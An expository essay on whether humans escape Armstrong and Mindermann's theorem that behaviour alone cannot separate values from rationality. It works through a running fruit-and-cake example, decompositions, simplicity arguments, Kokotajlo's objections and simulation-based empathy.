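# Whether human preference inference escapes the problem of separating values from rationality

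## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Preference inference is working out what someone wants from how they behave. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. A host guesses which guest would like more wine, and a parent decides that a crying child is tired rather than hungry. Economists infer preferences from records of purchases, and machine-learning researchers have, since about 2000, written algorithms that infer them from many kinds of recorded behaviour. All of them face the same difficulty, which is that what people do depends not only on what they want but also on what they believe, how far ahead they think and how often they fail to carry out their own plans. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to decide which part of it to attribute to wants and which to skill or error.

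In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong and the machine-learning researcher Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot settle this division, even for an observer who favours simple explanations. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with the host and the parent, who seem to do quite well.

### Ana, fruit and cake

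Ana chooses between fruit and cake twice a day, and she takes fruit every morning and cake every evening. Her flatmate does the shopping and wonders whether to stop buying cake. Perhaps Ana wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation in the evening, when she is tired. Or perhaps she wants cake and holds back in the morning because of a scruple that does her no good. Not buying cake would help her if she wants to be healthy, but if she wants cake, it would take away the one meal a day when she gets what she wants.

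Ana's *policy* is the complete rule for what she does in every situation. It covers her two daily meals, but also what she would eat if the fruit ran out, what she would do with a free slice of cake at noon, and what she would answer if the flatmate asked her. A *reward function*, written R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much Ana values taking that action there. A *planner*, written p, is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of Ana's foresight, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a *decomposition* of that policy, written (p, R).

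Ana's meals have at least three plausible decompositions. The numbers below are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on which one we choose.

| What Ana is like | Reward function | Planner | Her daily total now | Her daily total without cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants health, gives way to temptation | Fruit +1, cake −1, at any hour | Picks the better food in the morning, the worse one in the evening | 0 | +2 |
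| Wants cake, holds back needlessly | Cake +1, fruit −1, at any hour | Picks the worse food in the morning, the better one in the evening | 0 | −2 |
| Likes each food at its own time | Morning fruit and evening cake +1, the reverse −1 | Always picks the better food | +2 | 0 |

All three predict exactly the same meals for Ana, so a flatmate who only wants to know how much cake to buy can use any of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, make the same distinction between two uses of an inferred reward function. A function used to imitate someone need not match their real preferences as long as it helps with the imitation, but one used to find out what they prefer must match.

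Acting on this mistake can also do harm. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, warn that AI systems trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. A shopping service that took Ana for a contented cake-eater would make sure that she never ran out of cake. If she is in fact the health-seeker of the first row, the service would harm her more as it improved.

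*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the machine-learning term for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, starting from a reward function and looking for behaviour that earns high reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Assuming that the behaviour is optimal fixes the planner in advance, so the reward function is the only unknown.

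Inferring preferences from behavior can work well. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers fitted a model of drivers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. People driving a familiar route probably choose well enough that assuming they are optimal causes little error.

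If an algorithm assumes that Ana plans perfectly and lets the value of a food vary with the hour, it can only reach the explanation in the third row of the table. Many algorithms use a softer assumption, *noisy rationality*, on which people choose better options more often but make random errors. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose such an algorithm also assumes that Ana values a food equally at all hours. Since she chooses fruit half the time and cake the other half, it can only conclude that she values the two equally. It cannot consider temptation as an explanation, because temptation causes systematic errors and the model allows only random ones. The assumption that people choose near-optimally is still standard, and Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call it a big limitation in *Learning the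 Preferences of a Learning Agent*, because the person being observed may still be learning how to get what they want.

### Three ways in which behaviour underdetermines reward

Researchers call a reward function *unidentifiable* when no amount of data could determine it. The term covers at least three different problems, and only one of them is the problem in Ana's case.

**Rescaling.** Doubling every number in a row of the table and adding seven leaves Ana's preferences unchanged. She gets the extra seven whatever she eats, and the doubling changes only the unit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this to counting in dollars or in cents. It proves that R and αR + c, for any positive α and any constant c, lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. It handles the ambiguity by convention, shifting and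 scaling each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) then become (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1), which represent the same preferences.

Amin and Singh put a stranger case under the same heading, that of someone who values everything equally. Such a person has no reason to do one thing over another, so any behaviour is optimal for them, including Ana's. No series of experiments can therefore rule out that Ana values everything equally. Amin and Singh do not require an algorithm to recognise such a person, which is reasonable if one already believes that Ana cares about something.

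**Too few environments.** Ana might choose fruit in the morning because she likes it, or only because she can eat it while walking to the bus. Her choices fit both explanations as long as the cake needs a plate. If the cake were wrapped in paper, she could eat it on the walk too, and the two explanations would predict different choices.

Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little less and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Observing the agent again after moving the walls shows that it values y too. In another arrangement, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which begins to show how much it values each square.

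If the observer can build any environment, this process can run to completion. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst situations by offering the agent pairs in a knock-out tournament. For each remaining situation, it then offers a choice between that situation for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent's choice flips. The odds at that point give the situation's value. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Using a single environment works much less well. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10 points and five worth 1, the best single-maze method that Amin and Singh tried still had an error of more than 5 points on its worst square. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), watching an expert in one fixed environment determines the reward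 except for a "state-dependent potential", roughly a bonus that the person collects on entering a situation and gives up on leaving it, which leaves every choice unchanged.

**Unknown rationality.** Every step of Amin and Singh's procedure assumes that the agent chooses what is best for it, so if the agent takes the gamble, the gamble is worth more to it. Without that assumption, a choice no longer shows which option the agent values more. The choice depends on both p and R, and the observer cannot tell how much each contributed. Armstrong and Mindermann add this as a third kind of unidentifiability and regard it as worse than the other two, because watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily remove it.

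Suppose the flatmate tries anyway, by putting the cake on a high shelf, serving it at noon, and charging two euros a slice. In the limit, she learns Ana's whole policy and can predict what Ana would eat in any situation. Ana's behavior still fits both explanations, that she is tempted and that she is needlessly restrained, as long as the flatmate adjusts her account of when Ana errs. The tempted Ana might be weaker after a long day, for example, or the restrained Ana more scrupulous before noon. Armstrong and Mindermann start from this limit. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so further observation can't teach her anything, and ask what she can conclude about the reward.

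Even if Ana took steps to stop herself eating cake, that wouldn't settle which reading is right. Suppose she locks the cake away every morning and gives the key to a neighbour. Most people would take this as proof that she wants health and knows her own weakness. But if refusing cake at breakfast is her mistake, the same bad reason might well lead her to keep it from herself in the evening. An observer can count the lock as evidence that she wants health only by already assuming that her morning choices reflect what she wants.

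Sometimes even an observer who knows exactly how a person errs can't work out what the person wants. Skalse and Abate study agents who discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Psychologists find that this fits people better than a constant rate of discounting. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. Before the person buys the membership, the plan to buy it and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 for going home. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better, and the person can buy the membership and never use it.

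Skalse and Abate prove that when agents discount at a rate that isn't constant, as here, their behaviour does not in general contain enough information about R to identify the right policy for it. They also point out that "the right policy" is unclear, because the same person ranks the options differently at the desk and at the gym door. The flatmate has much the same problem with Ana, whose preferences differ between morning and evening.

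### The puzzle

Yet people judge cases like Ana's every day. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tested cases very close to hers on two groups totaling 120 people. One group saw a street map on which a character sets out by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and ends up going in. These subjects had already seen two trips that suggested the character preferred the cafe, and they rated temptation highest of four possible explanations. The other group saw the character take a longer route that avoided the donut shop, and they rated avoiding temptation highest.

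Another 50 people saw three trips, two ending at a donut shop and one at the cafe, and 54% of them judged that the character preferred the cafe. With a margin of error of 7 points, this is not a consensus, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply count choices, because then nearly everyone would have judged that he preferred donuts. Agreement also depended on what the subjects knew beforehand. People who had seen no earlier trips and had not been told that the character knew the neighbourhood more often wrote that he had not known about a nearer donut shop, or that he just liked this one better.

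So people do not treat each other as perfect planners. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* found the same in a separate set of experiments, where participants did not expect the decision makers they watched to maximise their utility perfectly. In the donut study, the map showed only routes. The subjects inferred temptation because they already knew that people often regret eating donuts and resolve to eat vegetarian lunches. They probably would not have inferred it if the buildings had been called Shop A and Shop B.

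Armstrong himself raised the resulting objection in *Is my result wrong*. One human can estimate what another wants by observing them, the other person will often agree that the estimate is right, and the estimate helps to predict what they do next. This looks like an inference from behaviour to preferences, which should be impossible according to the theorem. Either the theorem is wrong or people use something besides behaviour. Later work on reward learning, such as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), accepts the theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people use something besides behaviour. They argue that their result applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree about each other's wants and lapses must rely on "shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations". They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions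 about values or rationality that nobody can derive from observed behaviour. Agreement alone would not make such assumptions true, since two flatmates could agree about Ana mostly because they grew up with the same diet advice.

There are four main *supports* that people might add, meaning assumptions or information beyond the observed actions. The flatmate has a mind much like Ana's, so she can ask herself what she would be feeling if she ate cake at nine in the evening after fruit at breakfast. She has prior assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to slip, which make a craving a more likely explanation than a morning scruple. She knows her culture's scripts for diets, treats and resolutions, and so what a slice of cake at the end of the day usually means. She can also talk to Ana, who may say that she wishes she had not eaten the cake, although what Ana says is strictly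 another part of her policy.

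## What the impossibility theorem proves

Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument consists of very short proofs, but one step is only a conjecture. Critics have mainly attacked that step, so it matters which conclusions depend on it.

### Any reward function fits Ana's meals

The observer in the theorem knows Ana's whole policy, π, and where each action is likely to lead. For simplicity, π picks one definite action in every situation, and rewards run from −1 to 1. A situation can include its own history, so an evening after a bad day and an evening after a good day can be two situations in which Ana acts differently. A decomposition is a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair *compatible* with π.

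Armstrong and Mindermann prove in Theorem 1 that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. With this planner, Ana would eat fruit in the morning and cake in the evening even if she wanted only to skip every meal. Knowing π rules out only planners that could not produce it from any reward function, such as one that always picks the same food for both meals.

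It's tempting to dismiss this as a trick, since nobody plans by ignoring what they want. But an observer who throws out this planner is relying on a belief about how people plan, and Ana's meals did not give her that belief. The same gap appears if she reasons with probabilities. To work out how well R explains π, she has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

P(p) is how likely she thought each planner was before she considered the meals, and she can't compute the sum without it. Someone who expects people to slip when they are tired will choose different probabilities from someone who expects them to be too scrupulous when they are rested, and the two will reach opposite conclusions about Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

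More data about human behaviour wouldn't help. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that has every video feed in the world and predicts human behaviour perfectly. The AI still concludes that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that "it would not be wrong."

### Five explanations of the same meals

Suppose R gives Ana +1 for fruit and −1 for cake, and p picks the food with the higher reward in the morning and the one with the lower reward in the evening. Together, R and p describe Ana as wanting to be healthy but giving in at night.

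Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged, since −p(−R) = p(R) = π. For Ana, −R gives +1 for cake and −1 for fruit, and −p picks the worse food in the morning and the better one in the evening. The *negated pair* (−p, −R) therefore describes the Ana who wants cake but needlessly eats fruit at breakfast.

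There are also three *degenerate pairs*, which fit any policy trivially (Lemma 6 in the paper):

- The *indifferent* pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the planner that just outputs π.
- The *greedy* pair has a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 for the action that π would take and 0 for any other.
- The *anti-greedy* pair is the negative of the greedy one. Its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for anything else.

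*Regret* is the best possible policy's reward minus the actual policy's reward, both calculated with the same reward function. The last column below shows the change in Ana's daily total if the flatmate stops buying cake and Ana eats fruit in the evening instead.

| Decomposition | What Ana is like | Daily total | Best possible | Regret | Effect of no cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Wants health, gives in at night | 0 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
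| (−p, −R) | Wants cake, holds back in the morning | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Indifferent | Wants nothing, follows her policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Wants to do exactly what she does | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Anti-greedy | Dislikes exactly what she does, and does it | −2 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

(Armstrong and Mindermann give the regret of the anti-greedy pair as −1 per step. By their own definition it should be +1, since regret can't be negative.)

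All five rows predict the same meals, but the effect of removing the cake ranges from +2 to −2. Ana is doing equally badly in the first two rows, with a regret of 2 in each, yet they imply completely different remedies.

The greedy row describes the contented Ana from earlier, who likes each food at its own time, but with the numbers on a different scale. This is a sensible hypothesis for two meals a day, since many people do like fruit in the morning and cake at night. It becomes absurd only when applied to her whole life, because it then implies that she also wanted to miss her bus on Tuesday and leave her keys in the door. Someone who sees only a little of a person's behaviour may not be able to tell a degenerate explanation from a good one just by looking at the explanation.

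### How much a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a meal service takes over choosing both of Ana's meals. It doesn't know whether her reward function is R or −R, and it wants to limit the harm its choices could do.

Any menu that scores v under R scores −v under −R. The best possible score is 2 under either, so the menu's regret is 2 − v if Ana wants health and 2 + v if she wants cake. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more. The largest possible regret is 4, which results from serving two slices of cake to someone who wants fruit, or the reverse. No menu can therefore guarantee a regret below half of the worst case. One fruit and one cake, which is what Ana already eats, gives a regret of exactly 2 under both hypotheses. If the service instead assumes R and serves fruit twice, its regret could be 4.

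Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a possibly corrupted version of their true reward. Everitt and colleagues let rewards run from 0 to 1 and pair each reward function with its opposite, 1 minus the reward. They then choose a corruption for the opposite function that makes the agent's observations identical in both cases. Whatever the agent does over t steps, its total rewards under the two functions add up to t, so it can't do well on both. Its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy, even if it chooses actions at random.

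Their example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. The robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. In preference inference, the planner takes the place of the faulty sensor, because it stands between what the person wants and what the observer sees.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem. If the set of possible reward functions is broad enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. In the simplest example, either of two states might be the only valuable one, and the best an agent can do is alternate between them.

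The bound concerns the worst case over all reward functions and gives no reason to think the worst case is likely. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because they allowed every kind of corruption. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the regret theorem added little to the earlier result and advised them to emphasize simplicity, where their contribution was new.

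### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

The standard remedy for theorems like these is Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses over complicated ones. If we know nothing about a problem, no method of learning beats any other on average, but preferring simple hypotheses usually works well. The planner that ignores its input looks contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

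Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them, but a program that prints a million random digits has to contain more or less all of them.

The measure depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for their favourite decomposition, which would then always be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only *reasonable* languages, in which a few basic operations add at most a small number of bits, c. These operations include applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into the planner that always outputs it, and flipping the signs of both halves of a decomposition.

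Their Proposition 7 is that the degenerate pairs are then among the simplest of all decompositions. Take the shortest program for any compatible decomposition of Ana's policy, and suppose that it is 1,000,000 bits long. (The numbers here are made up.)

1. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now outputs π.
2. Add an instruction to wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, and set the reward function to zero. The program now outputs the indifferent pair.
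3. If the additions take 100 bits, the indifferent pair has a complexity of at most 1,000,100. No decomposition has a complexity below 1,000,000, so the indifferent pair is within 100 bits of the simplest.

The same steps, with a different wrapper, work for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

Proposition 8 covers the negated pair. Flipping two signs turns the true decomposition, whatever it is, into the negated one, and flipping them again turns it back. Each conversion takes at most c bits, so neither decomposition can be more than c bits longer than the other. In Ana's case, the two seem to be the same length, because the programs for p and −p need the same parts. A program for p has to check the clock, take the higher reward at one meal and take the lower reward at the other. A program for −p does the same with the two meals swapped.

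"Within c bits" is weaker than it may sound, because a simplicity prior typically halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit. A difference of only ten bits makes one hypothesis about a thousand times as likely as another. The reviewer who found the regret theorem unoriginal also complained that the constant in an earlier version of the proof could be large and that the paper gave no upper limit for it. This is a fair complaint about the degenerate pairs, but it matters less for the negated pair, since flipping a sign takes about as little code as any operation can.

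Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One could also penalise running time, since the greedy pair is slow because its planner recomputes Ana's policy for every action it considers. But the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself, so the penalty wouldn't rule it out. It wouldn't rule out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs either, provided that a planner may read the reward function's program and take a shortcut when it recognises that program.

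One could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that an observer could then combine degenerate pairs. For example, the observer could suppose that Ana wants nothing before noon and that after noon she wants to do exactly what she does. The observer could then move the dividing time to whatever point makes the planner and the reward function equally complex.

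### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann call a decomposition sensible if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. Nothing so far rules out that the sensible decomposition is the simplest one, with the degenerate pairs only slightly more complex. In Conjecture 9, they propose that its complexity is well above the minimum, so an observer who followed Occam's razor would not choose it. They can't prove this, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone who had one would be close to solving the whole problem.

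They argue that a sensible decomposition has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. In an experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. The decomposition has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such detail can be hard to specify even though people easily judge each other's mistakes. People also recognise faces easily, and that turned out to be very hard to write down as a program.

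They also argue that much of this detail isn't in the policy. Judgements about rationality differ between cultures and between people, and even one person's judgement may change. In one study, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling problem were rational, and some switched sides after hearing an argument. Decomposing Ana's policy requires settling many such questions, and each answer adds information that isn't in π.

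Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, and they haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as an indication, not a proof.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that these arguments make the wrong comparison. He argued that the relevant question is whether any program shorter than the intended decomposition generates the same policy, however complicated that decomposition is. He proposed the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that the intended decomposition is the simplest way to generate the policy. He didn't claim that the hypothesis was true, only that Armstrong and Mindermann had not ruled it out.

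The hypothesis is consistent with Proposition 7. The indifferent pair contains π, so its program must include a way to compute π. If the shortest way is to apply Ana's real planner to her real wants, then the indifferent pair's program contains the sensible pair's program and is longer by the length of the wrapper. In the example above, the sensible pair would take 1,000,000 bits and the indifferent pair 1,000,100, so a simplicity prior would strongly favour the sensible pair.

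Kokotajlo then responded to the three arguments for the conjecture. The sensible decomposition can be very complex and still be the simplest available, since human behaviour is complex however one generates it. The decomposition contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every recipe for the policy, including the shortest. The long search for a simple rule is unfinished, but physicists are also still searching for the laws of nature, and few people conclude from this that Occam's razor fails in physics.

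Kokotajlo extended the comparison with physics. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L its laws, and E everything that ever happens, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate explanations exist here too. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the only law could be "then E happens", or the initial conditions could be E itself with laws that do nothing. If near-simplest degenerate pairs were enough to defeat Occam's razor, they would defeat it in physics as well. He took this as a sign that the argument proves too much.

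Armstrong conceded that the formal case for simple degenerate pairs is much stronger than the one for a complex sensible pair, but he rejected the parallel with physics. Physicists are trying to predict what happens, he said, which corresponds to finding Ana's policy, and with unlimited data and reasoning they would be finished. The observer in the theorem already has the policy and must also split it into wants and rationality. Kokotajlo replied that physicists want a split too, because they need one to answer questions about what would have happened under other conditions. For example, under the law "then E happens", posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

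Another participant in the discussion pointed out a difference that seems more important. Physicists can see the same laws act on many states, since each moment provides a new one. An observer sees Ana's planner act on only one reward function, Ana's own, and never sees that function itself. The observer would be in something like the physicists' position if someone replaced Ana's wants every week, told the observer what the new ones were, and left the planner alone.

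Armstrong's main argument for the conjecture was that the sensible decomposition yields a complete map of Ana's biases, since one can use p and R to calculate her regret in every situation. The map would show that paying more because of a social security number is a bias and that paying more for better chocolate isn't. The degenerate pairs give only trivial maps, with the same regret everywhere. He compared the two kinds of decomposition to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two detailed pictures should be larger than one that unpacks into the first picture and a blank page, unless the second picture follows easily from the first.

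Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needed to show. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the map of biases follows easily from the policy, because the shortest recipe for the policy already contains p and R. Armstrong agreed that this was possible but said that somebody would have to support it, and that the failure so far to find a simple route from policy to biases counts against it. The exchange more or less ended there, without agreement on who had to prove what.

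A different participant doubted the hypothesis for a more general reason: there are probably many decompositions about as complex as the sensible one, so it would be quite a coincidence if the sensible one were the simplest. This participant would also have been astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drives what they do. If they don't, there is little reason to expect the shortest program for Ana's behaviour to divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. Kokotajlo objected to the argument from coincidence because most rivals of similar complexity are a good theory with a pointless twist added, so a search for the simplest theory finds the original first.

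He used similar reasoning against Proposition 8. Any theory has a doubly inverted version, so if simplicity couldn't separate a decomposition from its negative, it would be useless everywhere. Armstrong replied that Occam's razor clearly works in other fields, so this one must be different. The difference lies in how the theories are used. A physicist could swap positive and negative charge throughout the equations and predict the same experimental results, so it doesn't matter which version she uses. But someone who wants to help Ana discards p and acts on R alone. The two minus signs then no longer cancel, and the sign of R determines whether the flatmate should buy cake.

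Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor is ultimately insufficient, but he gave an example in its favour. Suppose a man talks about helping the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously, and chooses charities that achieve nothing. We can explain this by real concern for the poor plus a special excuse for each lapse, or by a wish to look concerned. Most of us choose the second explanation, largely because it is simpler. Simplicity seems to help us choose between these explanations, but only after we assume, as both do, that the man is reasonably good at getting what he wants. It gives no reason to prefer either explanation to its negated version, which in the second case is that he wants to look heartless and is very bad at it.

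This exchange doesn't affect Theorem 1, Lemma 6 or the regret bound. Propositions 7 and 8 also stand, as statements about decompositions of nearly equal simplicity. Conjecture 9 remains open, and so does the claim that a strict follower of Occam's razor would choose a degenerate explanation over the sensible one. Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation of Ana were among the simplest, the one with opposite values would be within a few bits of it, and for two meals a day the two appear to be equally simple.

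### What would count as an escape

When people judge Ana correctly, they seem to escape the theorem, but "escape" can mean three different things.

Successful human guesses about preferences don't show that the theorem is false. To show that, someone would have to find a mistake in a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a result about what follows from behaviour and a preference for simplicity, and they don't claim that nobody can guess right. A proof of Kokotajlo's hypothesis would be a considerable result and would refute the conjecture, but it wouldn't affect Theorem 1.

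Escaping the problem could also mean using evidence that the theorem leaves out. A person's policy covers everything they would do in any situation, but not how their brain arrives at it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a game of poker. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting as if he held that hand, and Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this situation, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other.

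Suppose we can read Alice's program. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both versions call, but we can tell from the code which one she is running, provided that the parts labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" stand for those things. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Inner workings are therefore new evidence, but an observer still needs some assumption to infer what someone wants from them.

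Ana's remarks about herself are part of her policy, so they are not new evidence in this sense. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, one participant suggested that a decomposition should have to fit remarks such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising". Armstrong replied that the listener would still need an assumption about when people speak truthfully and accurately.

The theorem does not prevent people from separating values from rationality by adding assumptions. Suppose the flatmate assumes that people make worse choices when they are tired. Ana is tired in the evening, when she eats cake, so the flatmate concludes that the cake is a mistake and the fruit shows what she wants. That one assumption is enough to select the health-seeking Ana over her negated twin. Armstrong accepts this in *Is my result wrong*, where he considers both his theorem and the everyday objection to it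 correct. He attributes the shared assumptions to machinery for empathy that differs little from person to person.

A commenter on the same essay thought that the result shows less about human values than it seems to. He argued that changing a few words would "prove" that computers have no files. A physical simulation of a computer can be complete without any reference to files, and identifying them requires an added rule, such as that files are what appears when someone opens the file viewer. A similar rule for values might be that people's actions serve their values better than most other possible actions would. Armstrong liked the comparison but didn't want to rely on it too heavily. The commenter's rule is itself a normative assumption, so the analogy supports the theorem at least as much as it weakens it. But it also suggests that the necessary assumption could be quite ordinary.

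How many assumptions people need is an open question. According to Armstrong, two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other pairs that are almost as degenerate would then take their place. Excluding those takes more information, and an observer who excluded them all would have more or less specified the sensible decomposition by hand. Even so, he guesses that a fairly small set of assumptions would be enough when combined with plenty of data. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that something workable lies between noisy rationality, which is too strong an assumption, and simplicity alone, which is too weak.

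The conclusion that human observers must share priors beyond simplicity is convincing, but the claim that people don't learn these priors from observation may be too strong. The theorem requires only that some of the assumptions come from something other than observation. A child could learn most of what she knows about tiredness and temptation by watching people, as long as she started with at least one assumption connecting what people do with what they want.

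## Using one's own mind as the model of another

Ana's flatmate can make sense of the evening cake without a theory of temptation. She can imagine resolving at breakfast to eat better, then coming home tired and finding cake in the fridge, and notice what she would do. Philosophers call this *simulation*, using one's own mind as a model of another person's instead of reasoning from general beliefs about how minds work. The philosopher Robert Gordon gave the example, in *Folk Psychology as Simulation* (1986), of chess players who picture the board from the other side and treat their opponent's pieces as their own.

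People often call this empathy, but the word also covers several other things. *The Nature of Empathy* (Spaulding, Svetlova and Read) lists imagining oneself in someone's situation alongside feeling what the other person feels and feeling bad about their suffering. The flatmate could simulate Ana without pitying her.

### One planner, several candidate wants

To simulate Ana, the flatmate first imagines Ana's situation as Ana sees it: the hour, the long day, and what Ana believes is in the fridge. The flatmate then pretends to want something, say to be healthy, and uses her own mind to decide what to do. If she decides to do what Ana did, she keeps that want as a candidate. Otherwise, she tries another.

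The flatmate's planner is p_F and Ana's is p_A. Theorem 1 depends on the observer's freedom to pick any planner, which the flatmate gives up if she assumes that p_A = p_F. Only the reward function is then unknown, and the candidates are those that satisfy p_F(R) = π. In the version with probabilities, she sets P(p_F) = 1, so the sum over planners reduces to the single term P(π | R, p_F).

Suppose the flatmate herself picks the better food in the morning and the worse one in the evening, when she is tired. If we ignore ties, Ana could prefer either food at each meal, which gives four possible sets of preferences.

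| What Ana might want | What the flatmate would then eat in the morning | What she would eat in the evening | Fits Ana's meals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit at both meals | Fruit | Cake | Yes |
| Cake at both meals | Cake | Fruit | No |
| Fruit in the morning, cake in the evening | Fruit | Fruit | No |
| Cake in the morning, fruit in the evening | Cake | Cake | No |

Only the health-seeking Ana remains, because the negated pair requires the planner −p_F and the greedy pair requires a planner that never slips. But this answer depends on what the flatmate is like. If she never slipped herself, she would keep only the third row. If she were needlessly scrupulous at breakfast and sensible at night, she would keep only the second. Each of these flatmates would apply the same procedure to the same meals and reach a single, confident answer.

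Some ambiguity remains even if the two planners are identical. The planner in the table depends only on which food Ana ranks higher, so her choices don't show whether she cares about food a little or a lot. A noisy planner would do better here, because someone who cares more makes fewer mistakes. Ana's choices also don't show wants she never has occasion to act on. Knowing exactly how someone errs doesn't always reveal what they want, as Skalse and Abate's gym member illustrated.

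Indifference, however, becomes easier to rule out. If the flatmate didn't care what she ate, she would probably take whatever was nearer, more or less at random. Her chance of matching Ana's pattern at all 14 of a week's meals would be 1 in 16,384.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour has to include a huge amount of detail about human error. Simulation also gets around this difficulty, because the flatmate already has a planner that contains the detail and doesn't have to write it down. The forum comment *I expected quite different argument for empathy* similarly argues that simulation is efficient, since other people are complex and hard to predict but each of us has a brain that is extremely good at simulating a human. Simulation works only as far as imagined choices resemble real ones. A flatmate who imagines the cake just after a large dinner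 may well underestimate how tempting it is.

### Armstrong's empathy modules

In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong explains people's apparent success against his theorem in a way that fits this picture. He supposes that each person has an *empathy module*, E, which takes in what someone does and returns an estimate of what they want. A second module, P, uses that estimate to predict what they will do next. Let h_A be the history of what Ana has done in ordinary circumstances, and let ȟ_A be her own inner record, including deliberations that nobody else can observe. With F for the flatmate and N for the neighbour, Armstrong's claim becomes:

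E_F(h_A) ≈ E_N(h_A) ≈ E_A(ȟ_A)

So the flatmate, the neighbour and Ana herself all reach similar conclusions about Ana, although Ana starts from better information. Armstrong's explanation is that the modules vary little from person to person because evolution is "colossally lazy". He also finds it unsurprising that people predict each other well, because P evolved together with E.

This explains why people agree about each other's wants, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. Three people who use nearly the same module would tend to agree even if it were wrong, so their agreement shows only that the module is common. Good predictions don't help either, since they fit the negated Ana equally well.

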